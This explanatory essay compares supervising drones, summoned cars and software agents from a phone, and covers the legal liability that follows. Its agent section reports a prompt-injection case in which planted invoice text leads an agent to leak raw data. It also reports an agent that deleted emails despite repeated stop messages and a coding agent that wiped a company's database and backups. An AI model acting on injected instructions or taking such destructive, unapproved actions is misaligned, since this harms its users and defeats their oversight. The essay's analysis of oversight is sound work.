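Once the drone is out of sight, the pilot looks back and forth between displays. *Effects of Threat Visibility and Geographic Knowledge on Attention Allocation* reports an experiment in which 40 people dealt with an approaching bird, a flock of birds, strong wind and a burning building on the route during simulated flights. They had a view from the drone's camera and a ground control display with a map. Some saw a road map and others a satellite map, and some received information about the area beforehand.

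The researchers measured each person's gaze transition entropy, which is lower when their next look is easier to predict from the last one. None of the map, the prior information or the kind of emergency had a significant effect on it. But how often people moved their eyes between the camera view and the control display differed between emergencies.

Those two results can both be true. Suppose there are only two displays, and the chance that the next look goes to the other display is *p*. If *p* is the same in both directions, the entropy in bits is:

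entropy = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Someone who switches displays 20% of the time has the same entropy, 0.72 bits, as someone who switches 80% of the time. They are equally predictable, although the first mostly stays on the same display and the second keeps going back and forth. A designer who looked only at entropy could therefore miss a large change in what people were doing.

A bird may appear in the camera picture before it affects any other reading, but strong wind may first show up as a falling speed or a battery that drains too quickly. These signs are easier to miss when the camera picture fills the phone's screen, so the app should keep the battery, speed and distance visible in every view.

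### One pilot and a hundred drones

Delivery companies want each pilot to supervise many drones, which would soon become impossible if the pilot had to watch every one. Checking 100 drones for two seconds each would take more than three minutes.

Adams, Sanchez and colleagues at Oregon State University worked with Wing, a drone delivery company, to test how much the number of drones matters (*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, 2024). Pilots supervised simulated deliveries over a 37-by-20-mile area around Dallas–Fort Worth. Each pilot did two one-hour trials, one planned to have 25 to 30 drones in the air and the other 80 to 100. In each trial, first one and later two crewed aircraft came near the operation, and then the weather turned bad.

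The researchers estimated the pilots' workload from their heart rate, breathing, eye movements, voice and muscle activity. Workload generally stayed in the normal range and did not differ significantly between the trials. The pilots' awareness of the situation was good to very good throughout. Adams and colleagues concluded that the results "debunk" the theory that more drones make a pilot perform worse.

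The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Only six pilots took part, so the experiment could have missed a real difference. All of them had more drones in the second session, when practice may have made the work easier. None of the planned events involved a faulty drone. The awareness questions were about crewed aircraft and whether the pilot expected to change the system's status, so a pilot could answer them well without knowing what any particular drone was doing.

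In the experiment, the pilots looked most at the display of crewed aircraft, then at Wing's interface. When the weather turned bad, they were expected to pause the whole operation rather than bring the drones down one by one. Watching the traffic and weather takes about the same effort for 100 drones as for 25. Adams and colleagues argue that the number of drones per pilot is probably the wrong measure for a system that responds to unexpected events quickly, predictably and without human help.

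Some simple arithmetic supports them. The share of a pilot's time that the drones' problems take up is:

share of time = number of drones × requests per drone per hour × hours per request

If 100 drones each need help once in 100 flying hours, and each request takes two minutes, the pilot gets about one request an hour and spends 3% of their time on requests. If only 20 drones each need help once every two hours, the pilot gets ten requests an hour and spends a third of their time on them. The smaller fleet is then ten times as much work. The chance that another request arrives while the pilot is handling one is also higher, at 28% compared with about 3% for the larger fleet.

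The calculation assumes that problems arrive independently, but a thunderstorm or a network failure can affect every drone at once. The number of drones then matters a great deal, unless they can all land safely by themselves. The calculation also counts only the problems that drones report. With so few requests, the pilot spends nearly the whole shift waiting for something rare, and people are bad at that kind of waiting.

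Reliable drones change what the pilot has to watch. The pilot looks for things that affect the whole fleet and for signs that the fleet's detection systems are missing something. For example, an aircraft that does not broadcast its position may not appear on the traffic display.

A company could test whether pilots still know where individual drones are by using the method in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response To Understand Situational Awareness*. The researchers gave pilots increasing numbers of drones, asked where particular ones were, and timed how long the pilots took to look at them. The questions in the Wing experiment didn't test this, and a company could include the test in ordinary training.

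None of this supports supervising a fleet from a phone. Wing's pilots had two large monitors, one showing traffic and the other showing the drones and weather. On a phone, the pilot would have to switch between these views. The result also doesn't apply to someone flying two ordinary camera drones at once. Those drones may avoid a tree, but the pilot generally has to keep them away from other aircraft, and cannot watch two parts of the sky at the same time.

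## Approving a software agent's actions from a phone

A software agent works on a computer with the files, programs and accounts that its user has given it, so there is no physical movement to watch. A person supervising it from a phone either answers its requests for permission or lets it work and stops it if something goes wrong. Most products allow both.

### What the phone offers

Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI are agents used mainly for writing software. All three can run on the supervisor's own computer while the supervisor uses a phone app to read their output, approve or refuse their actions and send new instructions.

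According to OpenAI's *Work with Codex from anywhere* (2026), the phone receives screenshots, terminal output (the text that commands produce), test results and diffs, which show the lines that changed in each file. GitHub lets the supervisor cancel the agent's current work. If a request gets answers from both the phone and the computer, the first one counts.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent, can forward its approval requests to a chat app. In the chat app Matrix, the user can answer with a single emoji, according to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*. A tick allows the command once, a cross refuses it, and an infinity sign allows it always, so a careless tap on the infinity sign also approves the command for future use.

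A phone makes information harder to check, though it leaves out less than one might expect. If it shows 30 lines at a time, a 400-line diff fills more than 13 screens. At the computer, the supervisor can also open a folder or run a command to check what is there. According to *Remote Control*, Anthropic's documentation for supervising Claude Code from another device, a terminal command typed into the phone app goes to the agent as a message instead of running. A supervisor deciding whether to let the agent delete a folder may therefore have to ask that same agent what the folder contains.

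Many supervisors now get few approval requests. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most paid plans have started in "auto mode", in which an automated check allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks risky ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the same default for most Claude apps from late October. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. According to Anthropic, the phone app still offers manual approval for sessions on the user's own computer, but not for those in the cloud.

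### One request, from proposal to answer

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor only the summary totals. One supplier's note contains planted instructions, an attack called prompt injection. The agent follows them and copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv, then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor.

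The request fits in a notification, and nothing in it looks wrong. The user has approved the recipient, and the file name is ordinary. To find the problem, the supervisor would have to open the file or scroll back to the step that created it, and nothing makes them do either. According to Panaversity's *Dispatch assign tasks from anywhere*, Dispatch, Anthropic's feature for sending tasks to a desktop computer by phone, lets them approve or deny directly from the notification.

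A more technical request would not help much. OpenClaw shows the full command, the folder it runs in and the program's location, but all of these could be accurate without revealing that the file contains raw invoice rows.

If nobody answers a permission request, the agent does not take the action. Claude Code keeps the request open indefinitely, and OpenClaw treats an expired request as refused. OpenClaw also refuses by default when it has no way to show the request to anyone, although its owner can loosen that setting.

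An iPhone's Focus mode or an Android phone's battery saving can delay notifications. A supervisor who approves a deletion two hours late may be deleting files that a colleague added after the request was sent, so the agent should check the folder again before it acts.

### How often people approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most requests are probably for routine commands, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work. They may read plans more carefully, or a plan may give them more to disagree with.

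To test whether people refuse requests they should refuse, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic was arguing for its automated check, and the testers had no projects of their own to lose. But even if people were three times as careful with their own work, they would miss more than half of such commands. In an earlier test, the check also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

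People change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns (uninterrupted stretches of the agent's work) to about 9%.

Anthropic reads this as a shift from approving each step to active monitoring. That is plausible, but an agent that nobody checks at each step may also go wrong more often before anyone steps in. Many interruptions had little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The interruption rate doesn't measure what share of harmful actions users stopped in time.

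*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request gave too little information to judge. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

None of these studies separates phone use from desktop use. A small screen and a busy street probably make people worse at judging requests. But someone who answers three notifications on a walk may be less tired than someone at a desk who has just clicked through sixty. The companies could settle this by recording which device sent each answer.

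### Short requests against full records

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the missing context matters. They divided 80 volunteers among four versions of an approval screen and asked each person to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
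| The exact action, the user's original instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

More context helped, but it took more time. Reviewing 100 requests a day would take about 27 minutes with the short description and about 64 with the full log. Few people would keep reviewing full logs for long, especially if unsafe requests were rare instead of half the total.

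The fourth version is the most promising for a phone. It included a statement that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows", which would fit in a notification, unlike a full log. Its improvement over the full log could be due to chance, because each version had only 20 reviewers. Such a statement also depends on software that tracks where each file's contents came from, and Hossain and colleagues' software missed 13 of 120 violations.

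Summaries can also make people too confident. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies with 12 people each. In the third, a redesigned summary helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

A full log can be wrong too. In the first of those studies, an agent ordering a pizza, garlic puffs and fries logged three items in the basket. The participant believed the log, but the basket contained only two. Someone supervising from a phone should therefore check the result itself, such as the basket or the attachment, before approving a payment or a message.

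### Halting an agent that does not wait

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked the software agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until told. The size of her inbox triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to save space. Compaction removed her instruction, and the agent began deleting emails.

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account and describes a screenshot of the messages she sent. At 6:00 pm she asked what the agent was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times. The agent carried on, and she had to run to the computer.

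The messages were instructions for the agent to act on, so they depended on the software that had already gone wrong. Letting go of Summon's button stops the car without requiring it to understand a sentence. A phone app for an agent needs a control that ends the running process whatever the agent is doing, and the supervisor needs to know where that control is.

Users can test the stop button by asking the agent to run a harmless script that writes the next number to a file every second, then pressing stop on the phone. The last number shows how long the command took to work. If the numbers keep growing, the button has stopped the conversation but not the script. The test is worth repeating with the phone offline, because Anthropic's message that the app has lost contact with the computer does not show whether the agent is still working.

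Sometimes a person couldn't press even a perfect stop button in time. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that it did so with a single command to the hosting company, Railway. The deletion took nine seconds, but Hossain's reviewers needed 16 seconds for even the shortest request. Nobody could have stopped the deletion partway either, because one command did all the damage.

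### The agent and the summoned car

| | Summoned car | Agent that waits for approval | Agent that runs until halted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor looks away | Keeps moving while the thumb stays down | Waits | Keeps working |
| Phone loses its connection | Stops | Waits | Can keep working |
| Time to prevent harm | Often a second or two | As long as the supervisor needs | Sometimes less than it takes to read the command |
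| What is easy to miss | Low objects and the far side of the car | Earlier steps that make the request unsafe | Those steps, and everything since the last look |
| Stopping it without the phone | Pull a door handle | Refuse at the computer | End the process at the computer |

When an agent waits for approval, the supervisor has no time limit but may still not know enough to decide. An agent that runs until halted has the same weakness as tap-to-stop, because it keeps going when the supervisor does nothing. It can also follow a harmless command with a disastrous one, without the visible warning a car gives as it approaches a wall. If the agent runs in the cloud, the supervisor can't physically reach the computer to stop it.

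### Why undoing matters more than reacting

Many of a software agent's mistakes can be reversed completely. If an earlier version of a project's files was saved in version control, a programmer can restore code that an agent has spoiled. Email in a trash folder is usually recoverable until the mail service empties it. A sent message usually can't be taken back, and a customer list can't be made private again once a stranger has copied it. A payment may be recoverable, but only if the bank or the recipient cooperates.

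Preparation can move an action from one group to the other. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, PocketOS's backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, and Railway's system erased them without requiring confirmation. A separate backup that the agent had no permission to delete would have preserved most of the data, even if nobody had noticed the deletion until the next morning. A ten-minute delay on outgoing email gives the supervisor far more time to cancel a message than faster reactions could.

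A supervisor can also use reversibility to decide which requests to review. In its autonomy study, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions it sampled were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would take four that cannot be undone. Reviewing those four with a full log, at 39 seconds each, would take less than three minutes, while approving all 500 from a short description would take more than two hours.

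The 0.8% is only a rough guide, because Claude did the classifying and nearly half the actions were in software engineering. An agent that answers customers' emails would have a much higher share. The software also has to recognise which actions are irreversible, and a script with a harmless-sounding name can perform one. Limiting the agent's permissions helps, since an agent without access to the payment system cannot make a payment by accident.

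Undoing a mistake also depends on noticing it. A deleted inbox is obvious, but a changed figure in a spreadsheet may go unseen for weeks. If backups last 30 days and someone checks the agent's work only once a quarter, the correct figure may be gone before anyone looks for it.

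## Deciding who is legally responsible

Suppose a summoned car reverses out of a bay in a British supermarket car park and breaks a pedestrian's ankle, while its owner stands 5 m away holding down the button. Three kinds of legal case could follow, and the owner might win one and lose another.

In a criminal case, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the owner committed an offence such as careless driving. In a negligence claim, the pedestrian seeks compensation from the owner and must show only that the owner's carelessness probably caused the injury. The owner's insurer normally pays. In a product liability claim, the pedestrian seeks compensation from the manufacturer and must show that the car was defective, but not that anyone was careless.

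There is very little case law on cars supervised by phone, so lawyers mostly have to apply rules written for people in the driver's seat. They would usually start by asking whether the owner was driving at all.

### Was the person outside the car driving it?

In Britain, a person can legally count as a driver while doing very little to control the car. The Law Commission's 2023 advice to the government cites the case of a drunk man who sat in the driving seat, released the parking brake and let the car roll 30 feet. The court convicted him even though the steering was locked and the keys were not in the ignition. In another case, a man pleaded guilty to dangerous driving in 2018 after he set his car's driver assistance to 40 miles per hour on a motorway and moved to the passenger seat.

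An owner who presses a button to make a car move has done at least as much as the man who released the brake. The Commission's working definition of a driver also covers people who only watch the car so they can intervene. Under that definition, failing to stop the car could itself be careless or dangerous driving.

Hong Kong officials also considered remote parking to be driving, according to the city's Transport Department. A driver who parked a car with a phone in their hand therefore broke the ban on holding a phone while driving. An exemption took effect on 1 March 2025.

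Britain had dealt with the same problem on 11 June 2018. *The Road Vehicles (Construction and Use) (Amendment) Regulations 2018* (2018) allow a driver to hold a phone if they are using it only for remote parking. The phone must let the car move only while the driver continuously activates the app, the signal holds and the phone is within 6 m of the car. According to the Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Road Vehicles (Construction and Use) (Amendment) 2018* (2018), more than 72% of 1,453 responses supported this change and matching changes to the Highway Code. Fewer than 24% favoured no change, mostly because the respondents distrusted or disliked automated vehicles in general.

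The exemption covers a driver who is using the phone "only" to park, so somebody who reads a message while holding the button is no longer covered. The conditions also apply to what the phone allows, so an app that works at 85 m, like the American version of Summon, would fall outside the exemption even if the driver stood 3 m from the car. If the UN raises its range limit to 15 m, the British and Hong Kong exemptions will still stop at 6 m until somebody amends them.

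The phone ban may not apply in the supermarket car park. The Law Commission explains that the regulations containing the ban apply only on roads, whereas most offences in the Road Traffic Act 1988 also apply in other public places. A car park open to shoppers is usually a public place, so the owner could be charged with careless driving there whether or not the phone met the conditions.

### How the Automated Vehicles Act treats someone outside the car

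Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will protect a "user-in-charge" from prosecution for the way a self-driving car drives. Under Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, a user-in-charge has to be in the vehicle and in a position to control it, so the immunity will not cover an owner using Summon from outside the car.

The car would not qualify as autonomous either. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) state that a vehicle is not travelling autonomously if somebody has to monitor it in order to intervene for safety. A human driver remains responsible unless the vehicle has authorised self-driving technology and the proper oversight.

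The Act also creates an offence of using a vehicle on a road or in another public place when nobody is controlling it or in a position to do so. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills someone. Unlike the definition of a user-in-charge, this offence does not expressly require the person to be in the vehicle. An owner 5 m away with a working stop control is therefore probably in a position to exercise control. This is less clear if the owner is inside a shop and their phone has lost its signal. The Department for Transport gives the example of a user-in-charge who moves to another seat and so can no longer exercise control, which suggests being close to the controls is not enough.

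Farm machinery is partly exempt. In a public place that is not a road, the offence does not cover vehicles designed mainly for a purpose other than carrying people or transporting goods by road. That would help a farmer whose driverless tractor works a field open to visitors. But the Law Commission notes that a "road" can be any identifiable route open to the public, even one closed to motor traffic, so a public footpath across the field might count as one.

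These provisions were not in force when the Act passed. *UK government's call for evidence on automated vehicle regulation* (Wright, Argo and Machin, 2026) explains that almost all of the Act depends on further regulations. The government's call for evidence on those regulations closed on 5 March 2026. Anyone relying on the Act will need to check which sections have taken effect.

### What Level 2 settles in the United States

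Tesla's description of Summon as a Level 2 system is good evidence that Tesla designed it for constant human supervision, but it does not determine who is legally the driver or who was at fault. SAE describes its levels as technical rather than legal. State laws define "driver" in their own ways, often including anyone in "actual physical control" of a vehicle. A court would have to decide whether holding a thumb on a phone counts as such control.

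California's motor-vehicle department took the view in 2019 that a person was operating a car summoned by phone. That view affected which rules Tesla had to follow, but it did not bind a jury deciding whether a particular owner had been careless.

### What the driver or pilot had to do

Once a court decides that the owner was driving, the owner has all of a driver's duties, including those on insurance, roadworthiness and reporting accidents. The Law Commission refers to a list of 81 common offences that may apply to a driver. In its view, someone who does part of the driving is responsible for all of it, so "the car was steering" is not a defence.

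British courts judge driving by the standard of a competent and careful driver and make no allowance for inexperience. Someone trying Summon for the first time would have to meet the same standard as someone who had used it for years.

Two older rules are harder to apply. The first requires a driver on a road to have proper control and "a full view of the road and traffic ahead". An owner standing behind the car may have neither. The maximum fine for a car is usually £1,000, with three penalty points. The second forbids leaving a vehicle on a road with its engine running unless a licensed driver attends it. The driver can attend it from outside, but probably has to be near enough to prevent interference. In one case, a court found that a driver asleep in the cab was attending the vehicle, so a driver can satisfy this rule without supervising.

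A business whose staff summon cars can be liable as well. It normally has to pay for an employee's negligence at work. It can also commit some offences itself, such as using a vehicle with bald tyres, even if the employee holding the phone could not have known the tyres were bald.

Drone rules are clearer than car rules about who is responsible, because they assign the duty before take-off. Under Part 107, the US rules for small drones, every flight has a remote pilot in command, who holds a certificate and is directly responsible for the operation. British and European rules also give duties to the operator, the person or company that runs the drone. By contrast, a car owner who lends a friend the phone used to supervise the car may never have considered which of them is the driver.

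The pilot's duty is also more specific than "monitor the surroundings", because it requires keeping the drone in sight. Investigators could therefore establish that the pilot in the Staten Island collision broke the rules without deciding what a reasonable person would have noticed. Tesla's advice on line of sight is inconsistent, which leaves more room for legal dispute.

### Could a careful supervisor have done it?

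A car reversing at 3 km/h towards a post half a metre away leaves its supervisor about 0.16 seconds to let go. No one could reliably react that quickly, however careful they were. British courts already take emergencies into account. The Law Commission cites the case of a driver whose lights failed on a motorway. He pulled onto the hard shoulder and hit an unlit vehicle he could not see, and the court quashed his conviction for careless driving.

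The owner in the supermarket car park could use the same argument, but prosecutors could reply that the owner was careless before the car moved. If the pedestrian was already behind the car, the owner should not have pressed the button. If a parked van hid the area behind the car, the owner should have stood somewhere else. Being unable to stop the car in time is a defence to a charge of stopping too late, but it may help to prove a charge of starting when it was unsafe.

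Official approval of a vehicle can help protect its driver from liability. British courts have held that drivers of approved vehicles should not be guilty of driving a dangerous vehicle if they have done nothing wrong. One such case, *R v Marchant*, involved an inherently dangerous agricultural machine. An owner who uses an approved remote parking feature as the manufacturer instructs is in a similar position, as long as the only complaint is about the car's design.

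The Law Commission has proposed a clearer defence for remote drivers. A driver would not be guilty if a competent and careful driver in the same circumstances would not have known about the problem or would not have avoided the offence. Those circumstances may include an inadequate signal or a badly designed workstation. But if a warning was on the screen, a driver could not use the defence by saying they had not looked. The users in the two American snow crashes, whose apps showed blocked cameras, would have struggled to meet that part of the test.

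A private owner would not get this defence, which covers only people who drive beyond line of sight for a licensed organisation. The Law Commission chose to leave out driving within line of sight because the UN rules on remote parking were already cautious and it knew of no specific concerns. If a court acquitted a company's driver, the regulator could still look for fault in the company, but the only organisation behind a private owner is the manufacturer.

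The proposals could make things worse for some owners. The Commission wants to make it an offence to drive beyond line of sight on a road or in a public place unless a licensed organisation oversees the vehicle. Taken literally, that would include an owner in a public car park who relies on the app's pictures to see what is behind the car. Parliament could write an exception for short-range parking, or it might decide that such owners should move to where they can see.

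As a quicker step, the Law Commission proposed a ban on driving a vehicle from beyond line of sight without a safety driver in it, unless the government grants an exemption. The project page records only that the government will decide whether to accept the Commission's conclusions.

### Was the product defective?

Someone hurt by a fully self-driving car in Britain has an easier claim than someone hurt by a car summoned by phone. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer has to pay for an accident that an automated vehicle causes while driving itself, and the victim need not prove fault. A summoned car that needs monitoring is not driving itself under the Act, so a pedestrian it hits would have to prove that the owner was careless or the car defective.

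The Law Commission wants to extend no-fault insurance to remote driving, but only when the driver is beyond line of sight of the vehicle. Its reasons apply equally to a summoned car. The driver, the software, the network or several of them together might have caused a crash, and an injured person has no good way to find out which.

The owner of a car that hits a pedestrian can defend a negligence claim by showing that the car had a hidden defect and that they took all reasonable care. The pedestrian would then have to sue the manufacturer. Insurers often pay because this defence is hard to prove. However, insurance brokers told the Law Commission that insurers might become less willing to do so as vehicles become more complicated. A claimant who sues the wrong party may also have to pay that party's legal costs, which could use up the compensation.

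#### The EU's new rules

EU Directive 2024/2853 replaces product liability rules from 1985. It is due to apply, through each member state's own law, to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, including phone apps, cars' driving software and software agents. Free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt.

A manufacturer's responsibility now continues after the sale. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market, but not if it came from an update under their control or from their failure to supply an update needed for safety.

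Suppose a car that can be summoned by phone is sold in Ireland in 2027, and an update in 2029 makes it worse at detecting gate arms. If the car then pushed a gate arm into a cyclist, the manufacturer could not defend itself by showing that the car was safe when it left the factory. The lack of an update could also make the car defective if the manufacturer had left a known problem with blocked cameras uncorrected for two years.

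A court can order the manufacturer to disclose its evidence to the claimant, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect when one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

The old rules generally continue to apply to cars already on the road. But under the directive's introductory text, a product counts as newly placed on the market when an update substantially modifies it. Lawyers may well argue over whether an update that adds a new version of Summon is a substantial modification.

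Only individuals can claim under the directive, and they cannot claim for damage to the defective product itself. An owner whose summoned car crushes their bicycle could claim for the bicycle but not for damage to the car. Destroyed or corrupted data counts as damage unless its owner used it for professional purposes. The directive could help someone whose agent deleted their family photographs, but not a company like PocketOS.

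#### Warnings and design in the United States

American product liability law varies by state, but someone suing over a feature like Summon would usually argue that the design was unsafe or the warnings inadequate. The manual's list of obstacles the car may miss helps Tesla argue that its warnings were adequate.

The manual is less useful to Tesla against a claim that the design was unsafe. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a warning is no substitute for a safer design that the manufacturer could reasonably have adopted. A claimant could argue, for example, that Tesla should have shown the supervisor a complete view around the car. The injured pedestrian also never agreed to the manual. Because the warnings are evidence of what the owner knew, they can weaken the owner's case even if they don't help Tesla much.

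### How courts divide the fault

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami decided *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a 2019 crash in Florida. The driver of a Model S had Autopilot on and his foot on the accelerator when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, killing a woman standing beside it and seriously injuring her boyfriend.

The jury put 67% of the fault on the driver and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Tesla said it would appeal. The driver had already settled with the claimants.

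Tesla had argued that the driver alone was to blame. The jury found him mostly to blame but still held Tesla liable, so proving that a supervisor was inattentive does not necessarily clear the manufacturer. But a jury's verdict does not bind other courts, and this driver was inside the car, with a steering wheel and a brake pedal. Someone outside with a phone has less power to prevent a crash, which should reduce their share of the fault, although their choice to send the car off with nobody in it might increase it.

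How much each party must pay depends on local law as well as its share of the fault. Suppose a court values the pedestrian's broken ankle at £60,000 and puts two-thirds of the fault on the owner and one-third on the manufacturer. In England the pedestrian can collect the full £60,000 from either, and the two then settle their shares of £40,000 and £20,000 between themselves. In Florida each defendant generally pays only its own share, so if the owner has no money or insurance, the pedestrian gets only the manufacturer's third. The new EU directive is closer to the English approach, in that the manufacturer of a defective product cannot reduce its payment to the pedestrian on the grounds that the supervisor was also careless.

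In most Summon crashes, nobody will examine whether the design was at fault. A £1,500 bumper doesn't justify hiring a software expert, so an insurer will usually treat the owner as the driver, pay for the damage to the other car and perhaps raise the owner's premium.

### Who holds the evidence: the Utah case

In May 2016 the Utah broadcaster KSL reported a dispute between Tesla and Jared Overton, a Model S owner. Overton had parked behind a trailer and gone into a building. When he came back about five minutes later, the car had driven into the trailer and its windscreen was broken.

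Tesla examined the car's logs and wrote to the user that the crash happened because he had not paid proper attention while using Summon. According to Tesla, he had started the feature from inside the car by pressing the park button twice. Someone supervising a car by phone would face the same problem of proof.

| Tesla's account, based on the logs | What the owner could contest |
|---|---|
| He pressed the park button twice, which requested Summon | Whether he meant to, since an accidental second press would look the same |
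| The car chimed and showed a message with a cancel button, which he did not press | Whether he noticed it while getting ready to leave |
| The car started three seconds after he closed the door | He said he had stood beside it for at least 20 seconds, talking to someone, and it had not moved |
| He was not attentive to the car's surroundings | The timings do not explain why the car failed to detect the trailer |

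Tesla's timings put about nine seconds between the button presses and the start of Summon. If Overton remembered correctly, he would have been standing next to the car when it drove off. The two accounts could not both be right about that, but a security camera or the person he was talking to might have settled it.

Tesla's explanation may well have been correct. People press buttons by accident, and an owner who did so would believe that the car had started by itself. But Tesla held the logs, chose which entries to describe, and interpreted them, and it would also have been at fault if the car had malfunctioned. Overton could question Tesla's conclusions but could not independently check the data.

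Even if every log entry was right, the owner may not have been solely at fault. The design made the mistake easy to make, because one extra press could send the empty car forwards nine seconds later. A control that moves the car only while someone holds it down would have prevented the crash, because nobody was there to hold it.

Missing data also mattered in *Benavides*. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that after Tesla said it did not have key data from the crash, an expert working for the claimants recovered it from the car's computer. Few owners with only minor damage could pay an expert to do this.

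Access to the evidence depends on where the owner lives. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given users of connected products a right to the data those products generate, if the manufacturer can readily obtain it. In the US, a federal law gives the owner rights over the data in a car's event data recorder. But the recorder usually triggers when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds, which may not happen when a summoned car nudges a post. The Summon logs, which are more useful, are separate from the recorder's data.

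In Britain, the Law Commission recommended that licensed remote driving organisations keep basic data for at least 39 months and share it with insurers who need it to decide a claim, but this would not cover private owners' cars. The Automated Vehicles Act provides for inspectors who can demand data and investigate incidents, including some on driveways, without assigning blame. But according to the Department for Transport, they investigate incidents involving authorised automated vehicles, which do not include summoned cars that need a supervisor.

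#### Private car parks and missing reports

Crashes on private land leave fewer records, partly because police often do not attend minor ones and NHTSA's crash-reporting order does not cover private car parks. State reporting rules vary. California requires drivers to report some crashes off the road if someone is hurt or another person's property suffers more than $1,000 of damage, but not if only their own property is damaged.

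The owner is still liable, because a person can be negligent on private land as well as on a road. But the injured person may have only a witness, the shop's security video and a log that the manufacturer holds as evidence. After a crash, the owner should exchange details, photograph the scene from where they were standing, note the software version and ask the manufacturer in writing to preserve the logs.

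Drone pilots have a stricter duty to report crashes than people who summon a car by phone. Under Part 107, a remote pilot must report a crash to the FAA within ten days if it seriously injures someone, knocks anyone unconscious or causes more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. As a result, there may be a federal record of a drone falling on a parked car but not of a summoned car reversing into one.

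### Is the supervisor a "moral crumple zone"?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people who work with automated machines often take the blame for failures they could hardly have prevented. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares these workers to the front of a car, which collapses in a crash and protects the people inside. By taking the blame, the workers protect the technology. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

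The argument runs roughly like this:

1. An automated system's designers, managers, software and operator all have some control over what it does.
2. Automation leaves the operator with a small part of that control, often the job of watching and stepping in when something fails.
3. People are bad at that job, especially when failures are rare.
4. After an accident, the public and the courts still look for the human who was closest to the controls.
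5. The operator therefore gets more of the blame than their share of the control justifies, and the company has less reason to fix the design.

The first two premises clearly apply to Summon, whose supervisor can do little except let go. The experiments on machines that rarely fail support the third premise.

The fourth is also well supported. The Law Commission described a current tendency to blame an individual when the organisation is mainly responsible. After an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but did not charge Uber. However, investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone for much of the trip, so the driver was partly to blame and had not simply run out of time to react.

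Elish's premises are stronger than the conclusion. In *Benavides*, the jury blamed the driver most but still imposed heavy damages on Tesla. Tesla also changed Summon six times while NHTSA was investigating the feature, even though its manual made owners responsible throughout. Elish's argument applies best to small crashes that an insurer settles quietly, because those put little pressure on anyone but the owner.

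The usual argument for holding the owner responsible is that a person who starts a machine should answer for it. The owner chooses to summon the car, picks the time and place, gets the convenience, and can always walk to the car and drive it instead. A pedestrian gets no benefit and has no say. If owners could blame the software whenever something went wrong, they would also have less reason to check behind the car before summoning it.

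This reply is convincing about the decision to start the car but much less so about what follows. An owner who summons a car through a crowd of children had plenty of time to think and chose badly. But if the owner walked around the car, chose a good place to stand and then failed to react within 0.16 seconds, they did nothing that deserves blame.

It may still be reasonable for that owner's insurer to pay. The pedestrian needs the money soon, and the insurer is much better able than the pedestrian to make a claim against a manufacturer. The 2018 Act already works this way for self-driving cars. Extending it to supervised cars would compensate victims without blaming supervisors for crashes they could not have prevented.

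### How people divide the blame in experiments

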